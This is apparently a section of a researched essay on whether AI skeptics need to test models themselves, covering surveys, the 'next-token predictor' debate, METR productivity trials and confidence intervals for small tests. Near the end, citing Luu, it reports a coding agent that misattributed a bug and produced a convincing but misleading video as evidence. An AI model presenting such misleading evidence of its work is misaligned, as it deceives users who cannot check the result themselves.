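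This answers the men well, because she took their advice and found the same kind of fault. But her test was small, with one news story and a handful of questions, and it went out of date quickly. Piper had already used o3 to locate the beach by the time the article appeared on 13 May.

But Preston mainly wanted to know what happens when people get their news from ChatGPT, so GPT-4o was the right choice. Testing the best agent on the market would have revealed little about the millions of students who were asking the free version about current events. The right model to test depends on the claim. A writer who claims that ChatGPT misinforms its users should test the version they have, but the claim that AI cannot quote a source accurately should be tested on the strongest model available. Preston's evidence supports the first claim, for early 2025.

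### Does the public underrate AI?

Mollick and Shumer both assume that people who use the free versions underestimate AI. A survey by Anthropic casts some doubt on this. In August 2026 the company asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions, according to a summary on the Korean programming forum PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

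*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, but only 5% of American workers thought the same of theirs.

Among adults who used AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. The researchers suspect that this difference in experience explains the disagreement more than any difference in how people think the labor market works. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment.

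This partly supports Piper. People who get more out of AI expect more from it, much as she says of programmers and economists. But the survey can't show that using AI changed their minds. People who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and the company's work may suit AI better than most jobs. Agreement also doesn't show that either group was right, since the researchers asked for opinions without checking them against tests.

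Still, the public does not seem to dismiss AI as useless. In Anthropic's earlier survey, 64% of Americans feared that people would lose their jobs to it, which suggests that they think it can do useful work. But Piper's complaint is about commentators, whom Sacher and colleagues did not survey separately.

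## How do skeptics answer, and how much can personal testing show?

Neither Harper nor Zitron appears to have replied to Piper directly. Piper wrote in The Argument that Harper keeps promoting his 2025 article as a rebuttal to the idea that AI will soon transform employment. But some of her readers objected in the comments, and other skeptics have answered similar arguments.

### Does a chatbot still only predict the next word?

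One commenter on the Harper column told Piper that Harper was right, because language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production. Fine-tuning and the hidden text that companies add to a conversation both shift the model's predictions, but the model still produces one token after another. The commenter thought the product was designed to feel like a mind and that Piper had mistaken it for something more than a predictor.

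The commenter has a point if Harper's description is taken literally. Claude does write by choosing likely tokens, so Piper went too far when she called the description false. But readers may still learn very little from it about what Claude can do.

Scott Alexander wrote his Astral Codex Ten essay in reply to these commenters, who he thinks confuse "levels of optimization". Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone working on a math problem isn't thinking about reproducing. At the next level down, neuroscientists increasingly think that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn to add partly because adding is the only way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child is still doing addition. Alexander thinks that a model trained to predict tokens also ends up with methods that look nothing like guessing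 the next word.

Alexander's best evidence that the phrase "predicts the next token" doesn't reveal how a model works comes from Anthropic researchers who studied how Claude decides where to end a line of text. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. To do it, Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. As he understands it, a separate internal dimension for every possible count would be wasteful, and a single dimension would be too imprecise. Claude instead places the counts along a spiral in six dimensions and compares numbers by rotating one spiral against another.

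So predicting tokens doesn't mean a model can't do much. But Alexander has not shown that Claude understands anything, and he acknowledges that some differences between brains and models may be important.

Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People*, a February 2026 newsletter responding to an article in *The New Yorker* and not to Piper, makes a stronger version of the commenter's objection. Andrej Karpathy had written a working language model in 200 lines of code. *A.I. Isn't People* argues that Claude differs from that model only in scale and efficiency, and asks at which step understanding would come in. But the 200 lines specify how to train and run a model, and don't contain the methods a large model acquires in training, such as Claude's spirals. A better argument in the newsletter is that a child can learn what a cat is from a handful of pictures while a machine needs a vast number, so the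 two probably don't work in the same way. Even so, a machine that learns differently may do the same job.

A skeptic can also keep the phrase "stochastic parrot" and accept nearly everything Piper says about what Claude does. Cognitive Resonance's *In defense of stochastic parrots*, also from February 2026, defends the phrase as a description of how the models work, but says fellow skeptics are wrong if they think the tools can never produce anything useful.

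### Critics who tried it

The same commenter had asked Claude, through a programming tool called aider, to add a major feature to a project. The commenter caught several bugs right away but took far longer to find subtler ones, with almost no help from Claude. The commenter called the result "at best break-even" compared with writing the code by hand, and only because they didn't know asyncio, a Python library the job required. If AI is so good at programming, the commenter asked, "where is the flood of software?"

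This is awkward for Piper, who expects people to change their minds once they use the models. But it was one project, and the commenter doesn't say which version of Claude they used. The commenter also suggests that Piper had a better experience because she wanted small programs of a familiar kind that nobody would have to maintain. That is plausible, and both may have described their own projects accurately.

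Another reader thought it hyperbolic to expect Claude to do whatever a smart, motivated human would do. The reader wrote that Claude Code was "shockingly good" but couldn't really operate software with a graphical interface, and asked whether Piper would give it a credit card and let it book a trip. Dean Ball's experience, quoted in *Claude Codes*, answers the first point. He got tired of Claude taking over his screen to test features, so he had it set up its own virtual computer for that. The credit card question is harder to answer, because booking a trip requires Claude to be reliable as well as capable.

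In *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now* (2025), the programmer Glyph described what happens when he reports a bad result from AI. If he used a free model, people tell him he should have paid for one. If he used ChatGPT, they say he should have used Claude, and if he used a chatbot, he should have used an agent. He wanted to know what setup would ever entitle him to draw a general conclusion.

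But Glyph also wrote that he had "woefully little experience with these tools" and had not managed to try the paid ones meaningfully. He objected to their energy use and to how companies got their training data, and he worried about the legal risk of putting AI-written code into other people's projects. Running a small model on his own computer would have avoided some of these problems, but he saw that its failures wouldn't answer people's praise for the big ones. Readers can therefore learn very little from his essay about the best tools of 2025, though it is good evidence that the advice is exasperating.

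Glyph closely read the record of someone else's test. A self-described AI skeptic had built new software with AI to test whether it could really program, and had published every change. Glyph imagined working that way and found the idea nauseating. He decided he wouldn't want such a tool even if it were free, ethical and much faster than writing code himself. No demonstration could refute that, because he was no longer making a claim about what AI can do.

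A programmer quoted in *Claude Codes* advises skeptics to try an agent in a field where they are experts, and to build something complex, so that they can judge the result. This is almost the opposite of the lesson from Piper's scornful journalists, who test AI on the one thing they do best. An expert will notice errors that an amateur would miss, but may generalize from a field where AI is unusually strong or weak. A careful tester would need to try tasks both inside and outside their own field.

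### When can a skeptic stop testing?

On 2 June 2025, the programmer Thomas Ptacek published an essay called "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts". In an update that Willison (2025) reproduced, he said he wanted to disrupt an "unproductive equilibrium of uninformed arguments". He began the essay by telling readers that if they had tried and failed to program with AI six months earlier, they weren't doing what serious users now did.

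In his reply, Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, Nik Suresh accepted that progress might have been so fast that skeptics who were right six months before were now wrong. "But then why did people sound exactly the same six months ago?" he asked. He saw little reason to trust the enthusiasts' excitement about new tools if they had been just as excited about the ones they now dismissed.

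Suresh is right that we can't learn anything from enthusiasm that never varies, but the tools may still have improved. He did look for evidence. He watched videos of people programming with AI, and their work seemed "okay" but not vastly faster than his own. He also asked programmers he respected. One of them, Nat Bennett, said that AI had just fixed the biggest performance problem in an application after a couple of sentences of instruction, and had made "an insane decision about exceptions at the same time". Another, Stefan Prandl, reported that an agent had spent five hours failing to repair some tests.

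Piper's rule is open to the same complaint, although Suresh was writing months before her columns. If every failure counts only until the next release, a skeptic can never finish testing. The best answer is to put dates on claims. "This model could not do this task in June 2025" stays true without further testing. Only a writer who says AI *can't* do something needs to know about the current models. Writers can also choose the model and tasks in advance, so that nobody can change the requirements after a bad result. Piper's private benchmarks work roughly like this.

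### Questions that testing can't answer

Zitron thinks he has no duty to find uses for AI. In a 2025 issue of his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, published before Piper's column about him, he told readers that finding a use case "isn't your job" because they are the customer. That argument is reasonable for a customer, but it is weaker for a journalist who tells 80,000 subscribers that the product has no uses.

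His main argument is about money, and one of Piper's readers agreed with him. Commenting on her column in The Argument, the reader asked who cared that Claude was worth $100 a month to her, "if as a society we're paying far more than we get back". One subscriber's satisfaction can't show whether society gets back what it pays, but Piper had offered hers only as evidence that AI has real uses.

Zitron also makes claims about what AI models can do. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu quotes him as saying in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Using the models could have corrected the second claim, since Claude Code had improved a great deal during 2025. By contrast, the journalist Timothy B. Lee found the errors in one of Zitron's estimates of Anthropic's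 revenue by reading the spreadsheet. Zitron had left out some days in February, counted ten days in March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one.

David Karpf, a professor who places himself firmly among the skeptics, concedes much more. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) wrote that AI coding tools have improved significantly. He doesn't program, so he relied on programmers "who otherwise strike me as smart people with good values". He calls the future that AI companies promise vaporware, and considers coding tools an "interesting, but bounded, phenomenon".

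Karpf reached an accurate view of coding agents without using one, so a writer can sometimes meet Piper's standard by asking the right people. The claim implied by the word "bounded", that AI won't do for other work what it has done for programming, is harder to check this way. Trying agents on other work, starting with Piper's list of errands, is one way to check it, though no test of today's models can show what later ones will do.

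Some writers object to using AI at all. In Spitfire News' *Why I Still Won't Use ChatGPT*, a journalist describes avoiding ChatGPT and most other generative AI because it is eroding what remains of traditional media and because it "easily manipulates your perception of reality". The second reason, if correct, counts against Piper's rule, since a tester whose perception has been manipulated is a poor judge. The journalist admits to having felt tempted by ChatGPT when desperate, and considers that temptation part of the danger.

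A writer can refuse to use ChatGPT and still report on newsroom layoffs or on people who have developed delusions. Cognitive Resonance argues that a tool's usefulness can be the reason to keep it out of schools, because students find chatbots useful for avoiding the effort through which they learn. Piper's rule would apply to these writers only if they also claimed that the tools don't work.

### Feeling faster and being faster

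Some skeptics doubt that people can judge AI by using it. Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer and writer, titled a 2025 essay *Trusting your own judgement on 'AI' is a huge risk*. Nat Bennett, who programs with AI, told Suresh that users might all be "getting punked by what's essentially a magic mirror". In *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must*, Glyph (2026) compared stories of impressive results to photographs of a slot machine paying a jackpot, which don't show that players win on average. He wants people with such stories to measure what they can and explain how they corrected for their biases, though he doesn't ask everyone to run a randomized trial.

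METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

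The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

As a measurement of AI, the first trial is now out of date. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, and reported on it in February 2026 in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

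METR did not trust these figures and thought they probably understated the benefit. Some programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study for the same reason, and AI may well have helped most with those tasks. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

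Piper is right that writers shouldn't use the 19% figure to describe current AI. But the developers were 19% slower while believing they were 20% faster, and that gap reflects how people judge their own productivity as well as how Claude 3.7 performed. A newer model may not remove it, so readers should be cautious about Piper's own estimate of what Claude is worth to her.

Piper's other results don't depend on a feeling. Her video game stopped crashing, and Claude correctly named her as the author of texts she had written. Even this sort of check can go wrong when the tester relies on the model to do the checking. Luu describes an example in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. An agent that had already attributed a bug to the wrong changes attributed it to another one, then produced a video of the software working before that change and failing after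 it. The video was convincing, but Luu felt something was wrong and tried to reproduce the bug by hand, whereas a columnist who can't program would have had only the video as evidence.

### Nine tasks out of ten

If a writer gives a model ten tasks and it succeeds at nine, that doesn't establish that the model works 90% of the time, because a model with a quite different success rate could easily have produced the same result.

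Call the true success rate *p*, and assume that the tasks are independent and typical of the work the writer cares about. The chance of at least nine successes is then *p*¹⁰ + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*). This falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 0.555, so with a lower rate, nine successes would be a surprising piece of luck. At the other end, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − *p*¹⁰, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 0.997. Statisticians call the range between these two values a 95% confidence interval. The same method gives these ranges for other results:

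| Result | Lowest plausible success rate | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 task | 2.5% | 100% |
| 1 failure in 1 task | 0% | 97.5% |
| 9 successes in 10 tasks | 55.5% | 99.7% |
| 90 successes in 100 tasks | 82.4% | 95.1% |

The difference between 55.5% and 99.7% matters to anyone who wants an agent to work alone. If a job requires ten such tasks to all succeed, a model at the top of the range will finish it about 97% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a model at the bottom.

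A single success proves that the model can do the task, but it is almost no evidence of how often the model will succeed. A single failure proves even less, since a model that succeeds 97% of the time will sometimes fail on the first try. Personal testing is therefore much better at refuting "AI can't do this" than at supporting it. Zitron made a related mistake in Where's Your Ed At when he wrote of agents, "They don't work at all." He cited Salesforce research in which agents succeeded at 58% of single-step tasks and 35% of longer ones. Those agents were too unreliable to use unsupervised, but they did complete some of the tasks.

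The calculation also assumes that the writer chose typical tasks and marked them correctly. More tasks of the same kind won't fix a biased choice. If Piper had given Claude 100 errands, she would have had a better estimate of how well it runs her errands, but not necessarily of how well it runs other people's.

A controlled evaluation also needs a baseline. When Goedecke tested Piper's photograph prompt in 2026, he gave o3 the same 200 images with her prompt and with a basic one, and measured how far the guesses were from the correct locations. The results showed that her prompt didn't help. Piper could not have learned this by counting the photographs o3 located with her prompt, because she would not have known how many it would have located without it.
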